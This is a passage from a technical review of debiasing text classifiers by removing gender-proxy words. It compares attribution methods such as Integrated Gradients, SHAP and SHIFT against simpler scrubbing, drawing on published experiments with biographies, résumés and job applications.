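The curves show the model's performance as more tokens disappear. A score of 100% means that performance collapsed at the first step, 0% means that the method did no better than masking random tokens, and a negative score means that it did worse. These are the results for RoBERTa, averaged over five training runs:

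| Task | IG | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 35.1% | 25.4% |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 32.9% | 26.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 56.7% | 50.7% |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 26.1% | 57.9% |
| Hospital records, type of anaemia | 12.5% | 18.2% |
| Artificial stories, one relevant sentence (bAbI-1) | 48.2% | 64.2% |
| Artificial stories, two relevant sentences (bAbI-2) | 42.0% | 57.8% |
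| Artificial stories, three relevant sentences (bAbI-3) | −27.9% | 34.0% |

IG beat random masking on most tasks, and it beat the plain gradient on the three tasks with short, ordinary texts. The hospital records have wide margins of error, so the differences there may be due to chance. The results also depend on the model. On SNLI, IG scored −13.9% with a smaller neural network. Madsen and colleagues conclude that nobody can recommend one method for every case, and that developers should test several on their own task. Biographies resemble film reviews more than hospital records in length and style, which is mildly encouraging for IG.

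Results on the diabetes records, which are very long and repetitive, show why the loop needs to recompute attributions in every round. On RoBERTa, IG did not clearly beat random masking when scores were computed only once, but it did when they were recomputed each round.

Recomputing the scores takes time. For the film reviews, Madsen and colleagues report 2 hours and 10 minutes of computing for IG and 10 minutes for the plain gradient. A developer could use the gradient in early rounds, when the candidates are obvious, and IG in later ones.

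Another way to save time is to avoid retraining in every round. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes a model fine-tuned on partly masked texts, so that its predictions stay reliable when more words are masked. The procedure still computes new scores after each masking step, and it checks that the masked texts remain similar to those the model was trained on. This would be a quick way to preview several rounds of removal. It can't replace the final retraining, because a model can't learn new proxies without being retrained.

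### How many words to remove per round

Removing one word at a time is the most careful approach. After each removal, the new scores show which word the model now relies on instead, so the developer may need to remove fewer words in total. When Madsen and colleagues tried this on the diabetes records, masking 10 tokens one by one and retraining each time lowered RoBERTa's performance from 76% to 55%. Masking about 51 tokens in a single step lowered it only to 65%, probably because many of those tokens mattered little once the others were masked.

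Removing one word per round is rarely practical with a vocabulary of thousands of words. A reasonable compromise is to remove the obvious words (pronouns, titles and names) together in the first round, then five or ten at a time. Small rounds make more sense further down the ranking. In the experiments by Madsen and colleagues, the largest drops usually came within the first 10% to 20% of tokens, and the rankings then became noisy.

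Alves, Amblard and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Unintended Bias of ML Models on Tabular and Textual Data*, suggest a way to choose the cut-off automatically. Their algorithm starts with the full ranking and drops the least important entries one at a time. It stops when the kurtosis of the scores, a measure of how much a few extreme values dominate, changes by more than a set amount. That amount is still an arbitrary choice, though perhaps a more stable one than the cut-off itself.

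### A fixed vocabulary or single occurrences

ROAR and its recursive version remove the highest-scoring tokens of each text separately. For debiasing, this could remove "air" from "air force" and keep it in "fresh air", but it can also leak the gender information it is supposed to hide.

Madsen and colleagues give the example of "bad" in film reviews. If the procedure masks "bad" only in negative reviews, where it supports the correct label, then any remaining "bad" indicates a positive review. They suspect this is why accuracy sometimes rose after more tokens were masked. Similarly, if a developer removes "air" only from texts where it indicates a man, the remaining uses will indicate a woman more strongly than before.

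The method is also harder to apply when gender isn't recorded. The researchers computed their scores for the correct gender label, which they knew. An employer without those labels would have to use the gender classifier's guess, and would remove the wrong words whenever the guess was wrong.

A fixed list avoids this kind of leak because it applies the same rule to every text. It can include phrases such as "air force", which keeps some of the benefit of looking at context. The list also has to cover related words. Alves and colleagues delete every occurrence of a listed word but ignore words with the same meaning, so a list containing "husband" would leave "spouse" in the text. The next round of attributions may find "spouse", but only if the classifier has started to use it.

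### Random controls, repeated runs and fresh texts

A smaller TPR gap after removal doesn't prove that the developer chose the right words, because shorter texts, a new training run or chance can also change the gap. As in ROAR, the developer can control for these by removing the same number of random words and retraining in the same way.

If removing 20 listed words narrows the gap from 9 points to 7, and removing 20 random words narrows it to 7.5, the choice of words accounts for only half a point. The random words should be about as common as the listed ones, because "she" may occur in half the texts and a randomly chosen word in only three texts. Drawing several random lists also helps, since one might happen to include "nursing".

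Training runs differ even on the same texts, because the new final layer starts with random values and the examples arrive in random order. The differences can be large. On the hardest set of artificial stories, RoBERTa's average accuracy before any masking was 81%, with a confidence interval from about 61% to 88%. Hooker and colleagues and Madsen and colleagues both used five runs per condition, which seems a sensible minimum. Even with five runs per round, ten rounds and an equal number of control runs require training the task classifier 100 times.

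The final test set matters because the developer looks at the checking set after every round. If ten versions of a classifier are equally biased, one will still have the smallest measured gap, and picking it will make the loop seem to have worked. Texts that weren't used to choose the words or the round give a more accurate measure of the gap.

### When to stop

The clearest reason to stop is that the classifier has reached its bias target. It makes more sense to set this target for the TPR gap than for leakage, because so many words carry some gender information that leakage may never fall to chance. The developer should also stop when accuracy has fallen by more than the amount fixed in step 1, when several rounds in a row do no better than the random control, or when the reviewers reject every new candidate. In that last case, the remaining gap comes from words that people consider relevant,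 so removing more words is not the right way to reduce it.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used a similar stopping rule in a loop that removes nothing. They train a model, find the inputs with the largest gradients, and train another model with a penalty for relying on them:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2$$

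Here *A*ₙ𝒹 is 1 if input *d* of example *n* is off limits and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the predicted probability of category *k*. At first, every *A*ₙ𝒹 is 0. After each round, inputs become off limits if their gradient is at least a set fraction (typically 67%) of the largest one. The loop ends when accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. The number of accurate models it has produced by then is a rough measure of how redundant the data is. For the three-word texts above, the loop should find a model based on "she", then one based on "her", and then a much weaker one based on "husband".

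Ross and colleagues tested the idea on small coloured images that a model could classify by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. With ordinary training, the model always learned the corner rule. In the second round it learned the top-row rule, and in the third its explanations were noisy and its accuracy was low, because no other rule was left. On online posts about atheism and Christianity, the most influential words changed from round to round while accuracy on the training texts mostly stayed high. Accuracy on new texts was unstable, which is another reason to use a separate test set.

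More rounds aren't always better. In one experiment, the researchers added grey squares to images of handwritten digits. The shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images, and the ordinary model got only 55% of the test images right. One round of the loop restored normal accuracy, but by the last round some models were using the squares again. A developer should therefore keep the classifier and the word list from every round, in case an earlier one works better.

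Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty to outright removal because a list of forbidden inputs may contain mistakes. If "children" is on the list and turns out to matter for recognising paediatricians, a penalised model can still use it a little, but it can also keep using "she" to the same limited extent.

### LimeOut and FixOut

Two related methods use explanations to decide whether a model needs fixing, then drop inputs and retrain. They mostly work on tables of data rather than text. In *LimeOut* (Bhargava, Couceiro and Napoli, 2020), the user lists the sensitive columns, such as sex and race, and LIME ranks the columns that matter most to the model overall. If at least two sensitive columns are in the top ten, then for each of these columns the method trains a model without it. It also trains one model without any of them, and averages the predictions of all these new models.

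This was tried on Adult, a set of census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Sex, race and marital status were all among the top ten features in a logistic regression model.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 82.65% |
| Without all three columns | 81.97% |
| LimeOut's average of four models | 84.18% |

The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it seems, because averaging several models often raises accuracy anyway. An average of four unedited models would have been a better comparison. The averaged model also still has access to all three sensitive columns. Each column is missing from only two of the four models, so sex still influences the result through the other two.

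*FixOut* (Alves, Bhargava and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to other explanation techniques and used SHAP in its experiments. In one result on the same census data, a proxy seems to have taken over from a sensitive column. With an AdaBoost model, the contribution of marital status shrank from −2.57 to −0.16, while that of "relationship", a column with values such as "husband" and "wife", went from 1.15 to −2.49 and became the largest in magnitude. The method left "relationship" in place because it wasn't listed as sensitive. Contributions in different models aren't strictly comparable, but a reviewer would surely have questioned that column in a second round.

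*Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) describes a similar case. When the researchers dropped marital status and retrained, the measured bias fell, but the remaining columns became more important. They warn that the approach may fail when other columns can stand in for the one removed.

For text, Alves and colleagues treat each word as a column. They applied FixOut to three racial terms in a hate speech classifier, and the terms fell from 7th, 12th and 14th place in the SHAP ranking to 55th, 29th and 30th. The method became less effective with more words, because most of the models are still trained on any given word (49 of 51 models for a list of 50 words). Dropping words in groups helped because fewer models were then trained on each word. For a long list of gendered words, training a single model without any of them is simpler and removes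 more of their influence.

### The loop with Integrated Gradients on gender

Nobody appears to have published results from several rounds of this loop using Integrated Gradients to find words that stand in for gender. The closest study, *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, 2025), describes its method as iterative but reports only one round of detection, removal and retraining.

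The researchers used 24,000 synthetic job applications, each with a biography from Bias in Bios and details such as education and experience. Every application had a fair score and one that the dataset's creators had deliberately biased by gender. The researchers trained a scoring model on the biased scores. BERT or RoBERTa turned each biography into numbers and stayed fixed throughout, so training changed only a small network on top of it.

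To find words that stood in for gender, they took these steps:

1. Compute IG scores for the predicted score, with padding tokens as the baseline for the text.
2. Keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens in each application.
3. Count how often each token appears among them, separately for men and women in four employment sectors, and list the top 30 in each of the eight groups. Leave out function words, adverbs and verbs with little meaning.
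4. Pick out the gendered words by inspecting the lists.
5. Replace these words, and people's names, with the mask token, then retrain on the biased scores.

In education, the women's lists included "children", "husband", "psychology" and "health", while the men's included "technology", "engineering" and "economics". "Family" appeared in the women's lists for healthcare and law. The researchers then shortlisted the 500 applicants with the highest predicted scores. Recall is the share of the 500 applicants with the highest fair scores who made this shortlist.

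| Training | Women on shortlist, BERT | Recall, BERT | Women on shortlist, RoBERTa | Recall, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair scores | 51.4% | 78.2% | 52.2% | 75.2% |
| Biased scores | 30.6% | 71.2% | 33.0% | 69.8% |
| Biased scores, words masked | 49.2% | 75.4% | 51.0% | 73.0% |

One round of removal and retraining almost equalised the shortlist and recovered more than half of the lost recall. This is a good result, but most developers face a harder problem. In this test, the bias in the scores depended only on gender, so hiding gender was enough to remove it. In real hiring data, past decisions may have penalised particular words or careers, and that penalty would remain after gender became hard to guess.

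The design also makes it hard to tell how much IG contributed. Peña and colleagues masked names along with the listed words. They report no control with random words, no repeated runs and no new gender classifier to measure leakage. They also used the same validation set to choose the words and measure the results.

Alexander and colleagues ran a similar single round on their recommendation letters, using SHAP and a word-frequency measure instead of IG. After removing explicit gender terms, they selected the top ten nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender, up to 60 words per method. They masked these words and retrained three models to predict the applicant's gender. Because they kept the two lists separate, they could compare attribution with simple counting, a comparison that was not made in the study of job applications. The job applications also come with gender-neutral versions of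 the biographies, and training on those would have shown how much removing the words found by IG adds to ordinary scrubbing.

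## What removing words has done in experiments

In most experiments on removing gendered words, researchers chose the words using SHAP, word counts, similarity to pronouns, or a list of obvious gender terms, rather than IG. Their results still matter for an IG-based list because they show how much gender information and bias remain after the words are removed, and how much accuracy drops. The results are easier to trust when the researchers retrained their models on the edited texts and compared their list with a simpler one.

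### Removing 40,000 words from real résumés

Parasurama and Sedoc ran the largest of these experiments, on 709,000 résumés sent to eight US technology firms. The applicants had stated their gender, and the firms had recorded who got a callback. Men and women often apply for different jobs, so a classifier could guess gender from occupation alone. To limit this, the researchers paired each man's résumé with a woman's that had the same degree and field of study, similar skills, and experience within two years of his. That left 348,000 résumés, half of them women's.

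They measured gender information by AUROC, the chance that a gender classifier correctly ranks a randomly chosen man and woman. A classifier based on word counts scored 0.85 on the matched résumés. Removing names, email addresses and web links lowered this to 0.78, and removing a short list of gendered words lowered it to 0.75. Removing hobbies found on a Wikipedia list made no further difference.

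BigBird, a relative of BERT built for long documents, scored 0.82 on the same stripped résumés. Parasurama and Sedoc used SHAP to find the words that BigBird relied on most, and then removed more and more of them from the test résumés:

| Top SHAP words removed | Gender AUROC | AUROC among applicants for the same job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
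| 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 20,000 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 40,000 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Removing the first hundred words, about as many as most reviewers would be willing to check, made almost no difference. A very large number of words in these résumés each carry very little information about gender.

The SHAP ranking also showed that the hand-made lists were incomplete. "Actress", "mom", "lady", "brother" and "his" were among BigBird's most predictive words because the list of gendered words omitted them, though it included "he", "him" and "mother". "Ballet" had remained after hobbies were removed. An attribution method is useful here even if it only catches such omissions. Other top words probably came from phrases. "Eagle" and "scout" pointed to men, presumably from "Eagle Scout", and "grace" and "hopper" pointed to women, presumably from the Grace Hopper conference for women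 in computing.

The fall from 0.82 to 0.54 probably overstates how well the removal hid gender, because Parasurama and Sedoc kept the original gender classifier throughout instead of retraining it on the words that were left. Minot and colleagues retrained at every level of deletion.

They also trained a BigBird model to predict callbacks and tested it on the reduced résumés. It performed as well as before until the gender AUROC fell to about 0.70, somewhere between 10,000 and 20,000 removed words. Its performance then declined, and it was useless by the time gender was almost completely hidden. They seem not to have retrained this model either, so part of the decline may come from unfamiliar, broken text. The 0.70 figure could therefore be too high or too low, because retraining might recover some of the screening performance but also some of the gender information. They also didn't measure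 whether the screening model treated men and women differently, before or after the removal.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, did train new gender classifiers, but only after a lighter edit. They used 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy, including essays, résumés, transcripts and recommendation letters. They hid applicants' names and used language models to neutralise pronouns, titles, family terms, gendered job titles and the names of organisations such as sororities. The AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.813, close to the 0.82 that BigBird reached on résumés without names, gendered words and hobbies. Saran and George's obituaries also still revealed gender after similar edits. Nobody has reported how well a new classifier can identify gender after another 10,000 words are removed.

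After the 0.813 result, Isley and colleagues replaced the search for words to remove with a more radical approach. They worked with admissions staff to define 396 relevant features of an applicant, such as coursework and work experience, and had a language model score every application on each. New classifiers could barely guess gender from these scores (0.617). The researchers then tested how well this method protected women from biased training data. They raised men's admission scores and lowered women's by an average of up to 2.5 points on a 4-to-20 scale, and trained models on the altered admission scores. At the largest bias, models using ordinary embeddings of the full texts ranked almost no women in the top 20%. Models using the 396 features selected the most gender-balanced and best-qualified classes of all the methods compared, including redaction.

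This avoids searching for proxies, but it takes a lot of expert time and doesn't help when the bias is tied to something on the list. When the researchers simulated a bias towards economics, business and engineering graduates, most of whom were men, the quality of the selected class fell as the bias grew.

### Targeted and random masking in biographies

Panda and colleagues measured the TPR gap directly. They fine-tuned BERT on Bias in Bios after masking pronouns and the words that nPMI linked to them, a method they call D-BIAS. They also tried several simpler alternatives, with five training runs for each. These included masking only the pronouns (scrubbing) and masking each word with a probability of 30%. The gaps below are root mean squares over the 28 occupations, and the last column is the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women.

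| Method | Accuracy | TPR gap (points) | Correlation with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.0% | 14.5 | 0.82 |
| D-BIAS | 84.4% | 8.8 | 0.73 |
| Scrubbing | 85.9% | 10.3 | 0.72 |
| Random masking | 85.4% | 11.0 | 0.74 |
| INLP | 85.0% | 11.3 | 0.80 |
| R-LACE, one direction | 85.1% | 11.7 | 0.79 |
| R-LACE, 100 directions | 85.0% | 11.5 | 0.79 |

D-BIAS had the smallest gap, and the improvement was large for some occupations. The gap fell from about 36 points to 12 for the occupation "model" and from about 21 to 9.5 for "pastor".

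Most of the improvement didn't require finding any proxies, though. D-BIAS narrowed the overall gap by 5.7 points, from 14.5 to 8.8, and scrubbing alone narrowed it by 4.2. Removing the proxy words as well narrowed it by another 1.5 points and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

Random masking narrowed the gap by 3.5 points, about 60% as much as D-BIAS did. It hides some of the pronouns too, and it probably discourages the classifier from depending heavily on any single word. The removal loop therefore needs a random control.

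Masking proxies with D-BIAS left smaller gaps than scrubbing did, but the correlation column shows that the gaps still followed the gender balance of occupations just as closely.

INLP and the similar R-LACE, which edit BERT's internal representations instead of the text, did worse on all three measures than scrubbing, the simplest edit to the text. This is a fairly weak test of representation editing as a whole, since newer methods remove more gender information.

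The baseline gap of 14.5 points most likely comes from the full text, although Panda and colleagues write that they used the scrubbed version of the biographies, with names and pronouns already blanked out. If they had, scrubbing would have had almost nothing left to remove and could hardly have narrowed the gap by 4.2 points.

Choosing the words carefully mattered much more in their other experiment, on toxic comments. They tested classifiers on artificial sentences that each mentioned one of 50 identity terms, and measured how often each classifier wrongly labeled a harmless sentence toxic. The average error rate across terms was 7.3% with ordinary training, 7.7% with either scrubbing or random masking, and 1.8% with D-BIAS. After scrubbing, the rates still varied widely from one term to another. They couldn't have varied if the terms had been masked in the test sentences too, so the masking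 must have applied only to the training texts. Hiding "gay" during fine-tuning didn't remove what BERT had learned in its general training about how the word was used on the web, but masking the insults that often accompany it apparently did help.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, chose proxies by their similarity to "he" and "she". They took biographies without pronouns, computed BERT's representation of every word in the vocabulary, and looked for reasonably common words whose representations were closest to those of the two pronouns. They checked by hand that the top 75 words were related to gender, removed them, and fine-tuned BERT again. Bias was lower in every occupation, as measured by the ratio of women's TPR to men's.

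Baksi and colleagues also tried leaving the words in and balancing the data by dropping biographies of whichever gender was more common in each occupation. This left the bias unchanged, but Chen and colleagues found that balancing reduced the TPR gap. It isn't clear why the results differ. Baksi and colleagues describe the bias with and without balancing as perfectly correlated, which would be surprising for two separately trained models, so their result is worth replicating.

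Their study gives its results for the 75 words only as charts, without accuracy figures or a comparison with 75 random words. That comparison is important because of Panda and colleagues' random masking result. Choosing words by how far their embeddings point in a "female" direction, calculated from the differences between pairs of gendered words, gave a similar reduction. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one particular list, but removing other words might have helped too.

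In the same study, adding random noise to BERT's embeddings before fine-tuning barely changed the finished classifier's bias. The share of women in each occupation's training biographies explained more of the bias than BERT's own associations did. Both results favour intervening on the training texts rather than on BERT itself.

### Deleting pronouns or switching off internal features

IG can also score the features inside a language model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used it this way in a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). SHIFT depends on sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as a sum of features:

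$$x \approx \sum_i f_i v_i + b$$

Here *x* is the list of internal numbers at some point in the model, each *v*ᵢ is a fixed direction for one feature, *f*ᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, and *b* is a constant. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often tell what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it. A feature might respond to "she" or to language typical of women's biographies.

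The method has four steps:

1. Use IG to estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's error.
2. Have a person inspect the most influential features and decide which are irrelevant to the task.
3. Switch those features off by setting them to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on what remains.

For a feature with activation *a*, the estimated effect of switching it off is

$$-a\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\frac{k}{N}a}$$

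where *m* is the classifier's error and *N* is 10. Apart from the minus sign, this is the IG formula with a baseline of zero. The procedure is also much the same as one round of the removal loop for words.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on an extreme version of Bias in Bios with two occupations. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could get every training example right by looking only at gender. The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. They trained a linear classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, then inspected 67 features and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant. The test measured the classifier's use of gender, not gender leakage. On the balanced data, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time before the features were switched off and 54.0% afterwards,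 where 50% would mean no relationship.

The 2025 post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports a much simpler solution, which is to delete pronouns and gendered titles from the same biased training data and train a new linear classifier ("probe") on the rest. The table combines these results with those of Marks and colleagues. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among male nurses, female nurses, male professors and female professors.

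| Method | Accuracy on balanced data | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT, 55 features off | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Only the 10 embedding features off | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 features off | 84% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words deleted, layer 4 | 86.5% | – |
| Gendered words deleted, layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

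The post compares the 93.7% with the biased probe's accuracy, reported as 63%. This somewhat overstates the benefit of deletion, because the biased probe used Pythia's layer 4 and the best deletion result came from layer 1. With both at layer 4, deletion reached 86.5%, a little below SHIFT without retraining and well below SHIFT with it. Even so, deletion achieved most of SHIFT's improvement at layer 4, and all of it at layer 1, with a few lines of code and no sparse autoencoders.

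The fourth and fifth rows suggest why. Features taken directly from the embeddings mostly represent particular tokens, so switching off the ones for "she" and "her" is close to deleting those words. Switching off ten embedding features was enough for most of the improvement. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, had already found that switching off embedding features alone gave 86%, compared with 88% for features from all parts of the model.

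Sam Marks replied to the post and accepted its main criticism. He thought the experiment had shown that SHIFT works as intended, but not that it beats simpler methods. He worried that SHIFT might succeed on this task only because it amounts to deleting gendered words, in which case it could fail wherever deletion fails. He saw only very weak evidence that it would work more generally, and suggested testing both methods on other tasks, such as Amazon reviews. He noted that SHIFT has the advantage of being able to reveal an unwanted pattern nobody had noticed, whereas a developer has to know which words to delete.

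Attributions on words share that advantage, but the experiment doesn't test it, because everyone involved knew from the start that the problem was gender.

A test with two occupations is also much easier than most real tasks. Nurses and professors describe their work in very different words, so once the pronouns are gone, job words are the most obvious words left to learn from. Panda and colleagues used all 28 occupations, so their classifier had to tell nurses from physicians and paralegals from attorneys. Masking pronouns in that experiment left a TPR gap of 10.3 points.

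The results also depend on the model. Karvonen and colleagues added a second pair, architects and journalists, and got similar results with Pythia. But with Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, the classifier trained on male professors and female nurses relied mainly on occupation from the beginning. It identified occupation correctly 86% of the time on balanced data, which left little gender bias to remove. The researchers therefore reversed the test for that model, removing occupation to improve its guesses about gender. Batch size, the number of examples the classifier sees before each adjustment, also changed how much it relied on gender.

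Researchers still use the test. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares its method with SHIFT on these biographies and reports similar or slightly better accuracy, but doesn't include deleting words as a baseline.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, set out assumptions that help explain when explicit gender terms are the whole problem. They assume that a person's occupation determines the job-related content of the biography, and that gender shows only in other parts, such as names and pronouns. If so, rewriting a biography *x* for gender *s* shifts the classifier's log-odds by a fixed amount:

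$$\operatorname{logit} M(x_s) = \operatorname{logit} f^*(x) + \log\frac{P(S=s \mid Y=1)}{P(S=s \mid Y=0)}$$

*M* is the classifier's probability for occupation 1, *f*\* is the best prediction from the job-related content alone, and the last term compares how common that gender is in the two occupations. If 90% of nurses in the training data are women and 45% of professors are, "she" doubles the odds of "nurse", whatever else the biography contains.

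Matton and colleagues use this to correct a classifier without retraining it. A language model rewrites each new biography once for each gender, and the method averages the classifier's predictions. A variant uses a single rewrite with no references to gender. This often worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on balanced data, which makes it attractive when retraining isn't possible. But the assumption fails when women and men in the same job write differently about it. If female professors mention yoga more often than male professors do, the word stays in every version of the text and still influences the classifier.

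### Shortlists from synthetic job applications

Several researchers have tested text edits on the synthetic job applications from Peña and colleagues' IG experiment. Like Peña and colleagues, they trained a model on the gender-biased scores and checked whom it would shortlist.

In *Gender and Ethnicity Bias Mitigation in Automatic Recruitment*, a bachelor's thesis at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, Petkova (2025) combined scrubbing with translation. She first removed names, titles and pronouns and replaced words like "fireman" and "mother" with gender-neutral ones like "firefighter" and "parent". She then translated each biography into French and back to remove differences in style between men's and women's biographies. The scoring model used BERT to represent the biographies, and Petkova trained one version on the original texts and another on the edited ones.

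Women's share of the top 100 candidates rose from 23% to 44%, and their share of the top ten rose from 10% to 50%, which is only four more women. The model's average error against the fair scores hardly changed (0.050 before and 0.049 after), while its error against the biased scores rose from 0.018 to 0.043. This is the desired result, because a model that ignores gender should be worse at reproducing scores that depend on it. The same treatment did little to reduce ethnic bias, which Petkova attributes to the biographies containing little information about ethnicity.

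The thesis doesn't separate the effect of translation from that of scrubbing, but a 2026 study from the same university tested scrubbing without translation. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained scoring models on nine kinds of embeddings, using either the original biographies or the dataset's own scrubbed versions. With BERT, the number of women in the top 100 rose from 21 with the original biographies to 42 with the scrubbed ones (converted from the reported ratios). This is almost the same improvement as Petkova's, so translation may have added very little. The comparison is rough because the 2026 models had a different design and the researchers also considered fairness when choosing their settings.

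They also left the biographies unchanged and trained the model to make an attached gender classifier fail. With BERT, this raised the number of women in the top 100 only to 26. Across all nine embeddings, it produced 26 to 41 women, compared with 40 to 48 for scrubbing. Combining the two methods gave 39 to 47, so the extra training did not consistently improve the gender balance once the obvious words were gone. It did raise the share of the truly best candidates who made the shortlist for eight of the nine embeddings.

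Leakage was a poor predictor of these outcomes. After scrubbing, new classifiers predicted gender most accurately (80.2%) from the embeddings of OpenAI's larger model, yet the scoring model built on those embeddings shortlisted 46 women, the second-highest number. The classifiers were least accurate (74.5%) with fastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed embedding, and the fastText shortlist had 42 women.

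As in the IG experiment, the bias in the scores depended only on gender, so scrubbing may work less well on real applications. Scrubbing also does so well on this dataset that it is hard to tell how much the IG words contributed to Peña and colleagues' nearly even shortlist.

### The results side by side

The table's rows can't be ranked against each other because their tasks and measures differ. A dash means the researchers didn't report a figure. The results for synthetic applications are from BERT.

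| Study | What was removed | Retrained? | Gender leakage | Difference between men and women | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasurama and Sedoc | Up to 40,000 words chosen by SHAP | No | AUROC 0.82 → 0.54 | – | No loss down to a gender AUROC of about 0.70 |
| Isley and colleagues | Explicit gender terms | Yes | AUROC 0.996 → 0.813 | – | – |
| Panda and colleagues | Pronouns and words chosen by nPMI | Yes | – | TPR gap 14.5 → 8.8 points | Accuracy 86.0% → 84.4% |
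| Panda and colleagues | Pronouns only | Yes | – | TPR gap 14.5 → 10.3 points | Accuracy 86.0% → 85.9% |
| Panda and colleagues | Random 30% of words | Yes | – | TPR gap 14.5 → 11.0 points | Accuracy 86.0% → 85.4% |
| Baksi and colleagues | 75 words close to pronouns | Yes | – | Smaller in every occupation | – |
| *SHIFT relies on token-level features* | Pronouns and titles | Yes | – | Worst group 89.2% | Accuracy 63% → 93.7% (different layers) |
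| Petkova | Explicit gender terms, plus translation | Yes | – | Women in top 100: 23 → 44 | Error against fair scores 0.050 → 0.049 |
| Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys | Explicit gender terms | Yes | Accuracy 99.0% → 77.4% | Women in top 100: 21 → 42 | Average recall 65.5% → 74.1% |
| Peña and colleagues | Names and words chosen with IG | Yes | – | Women in top 500: 30.6% → 49.2% | Recall 71.2% → 75.4% |

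## Why an attribution neither proves nor rules out bias

These experiments tested whether removing words had worked by measuring shortlists, error rates or gender leakage. Checking the attributions again would have been quicker, but a high score on "she" doesn't prove bias and a score of zero doesn't rule it out, partly because people use "bias" for several different things.

Suppose a classifier gives a biography a lower score for "surgeon" if it contains "husband". The word causes the lower score if replacing only that word with "wife" would raise it, which anyone who can run the classifier can check. Running the classifier can't show why "husband" seldom occurs in surgeons' biographies. Hospitals may have turned women away, fewer women may have applied, or female surgeons may leave their families out of their biographies. Choosing between these explanations takes evidence about surgeons.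 Whether the lower score is unfair depends on what the classifier is for. Most people would object to it in a hiring tool, but perhaps not in a tool that helps historians sort old biographies.

According to Sarpong and Commey, using an attribution method to answer a question it was not designed for leads to failures, including reading attributions as causal. For causal claims, they propose using an explicit causal model.

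Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, distinguish outcome fairness from procedural fairness. A résumé-sorting system might have fair outcomes if it accepts men and women at the same rate, and a fair procedure if it relies only on features related to skill. Attributions are evidence about the procedure, and a system can have a fair procedure but unfair outcomes, or the reverse.

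### High scores on gendered words

The best argument for treating a high score on "she" as proof of bias is that the word has no bearing on anyone's ability to perform surgery, so a classifier that uses it treats men and women differently, whatever the results.

In extreme cases, the attribution scores do match the bias. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, trained classifiers on biographies from five medical occupations, after removing all the male nurses and female surgeons from the training data. Most of the classifiers had an F1 score of zero for male nurses and 15 to 49 for female surgeons. In their attributions, "she" and "her" had high positive scores for female nurses, and "he" had a negative score for male nurses. Only the classifier trained on gender-neutral wording had an F1 score above 60 for both groups.

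A high attribution for "she" doesn't show who benefits overall. Suppose that words like "children" lower female surgeons' scores by 0.1 on average, and that the classifier adds 0.1 for "she". Men and women then get the same average score. "She" has a substantial attribution, but deleting the word would open a gap of 0.1. Someone who cares about how the classifier reaches its scores may still object to its use of "she", even though the word reduces the difference in outcomes.

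Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions*, avoid this ambiguity by attributing the gap instead of the prediction. They switch off one input at a time, by setting its attention weight to zero, and calculate

$$\text{effect of input } k = \text{gap with all inputs} - \text{gap without input } k$$

A positive result means that the input widens the gap between groups, and a negative result means that the input narrows it. In the example, "she" would get 0 − 0.1 = −0.1.

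A few striking attributions are also weak evidence of how a classifier behaves in general. Balkır and colleagues searched a large archive of language-processing papers for studies that used explanations to investigate social bias. They found only a handful, mostly about hate speech, and all but one used attributions just to illustrate a bias with a few examples. To support a claim about women in general, a developer needs to collect scores from many texts and compare those for women with those for men.

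### Low scores on gendered words

Low scores look like good evidence that a classifier ignores gender, because IG gives a score of zero to any input the classifier doesn't use, and its scores add up to the whole difference in output between the input and the baseline (completeness). A study of cancer drug trials used similar reasoning, taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival results.

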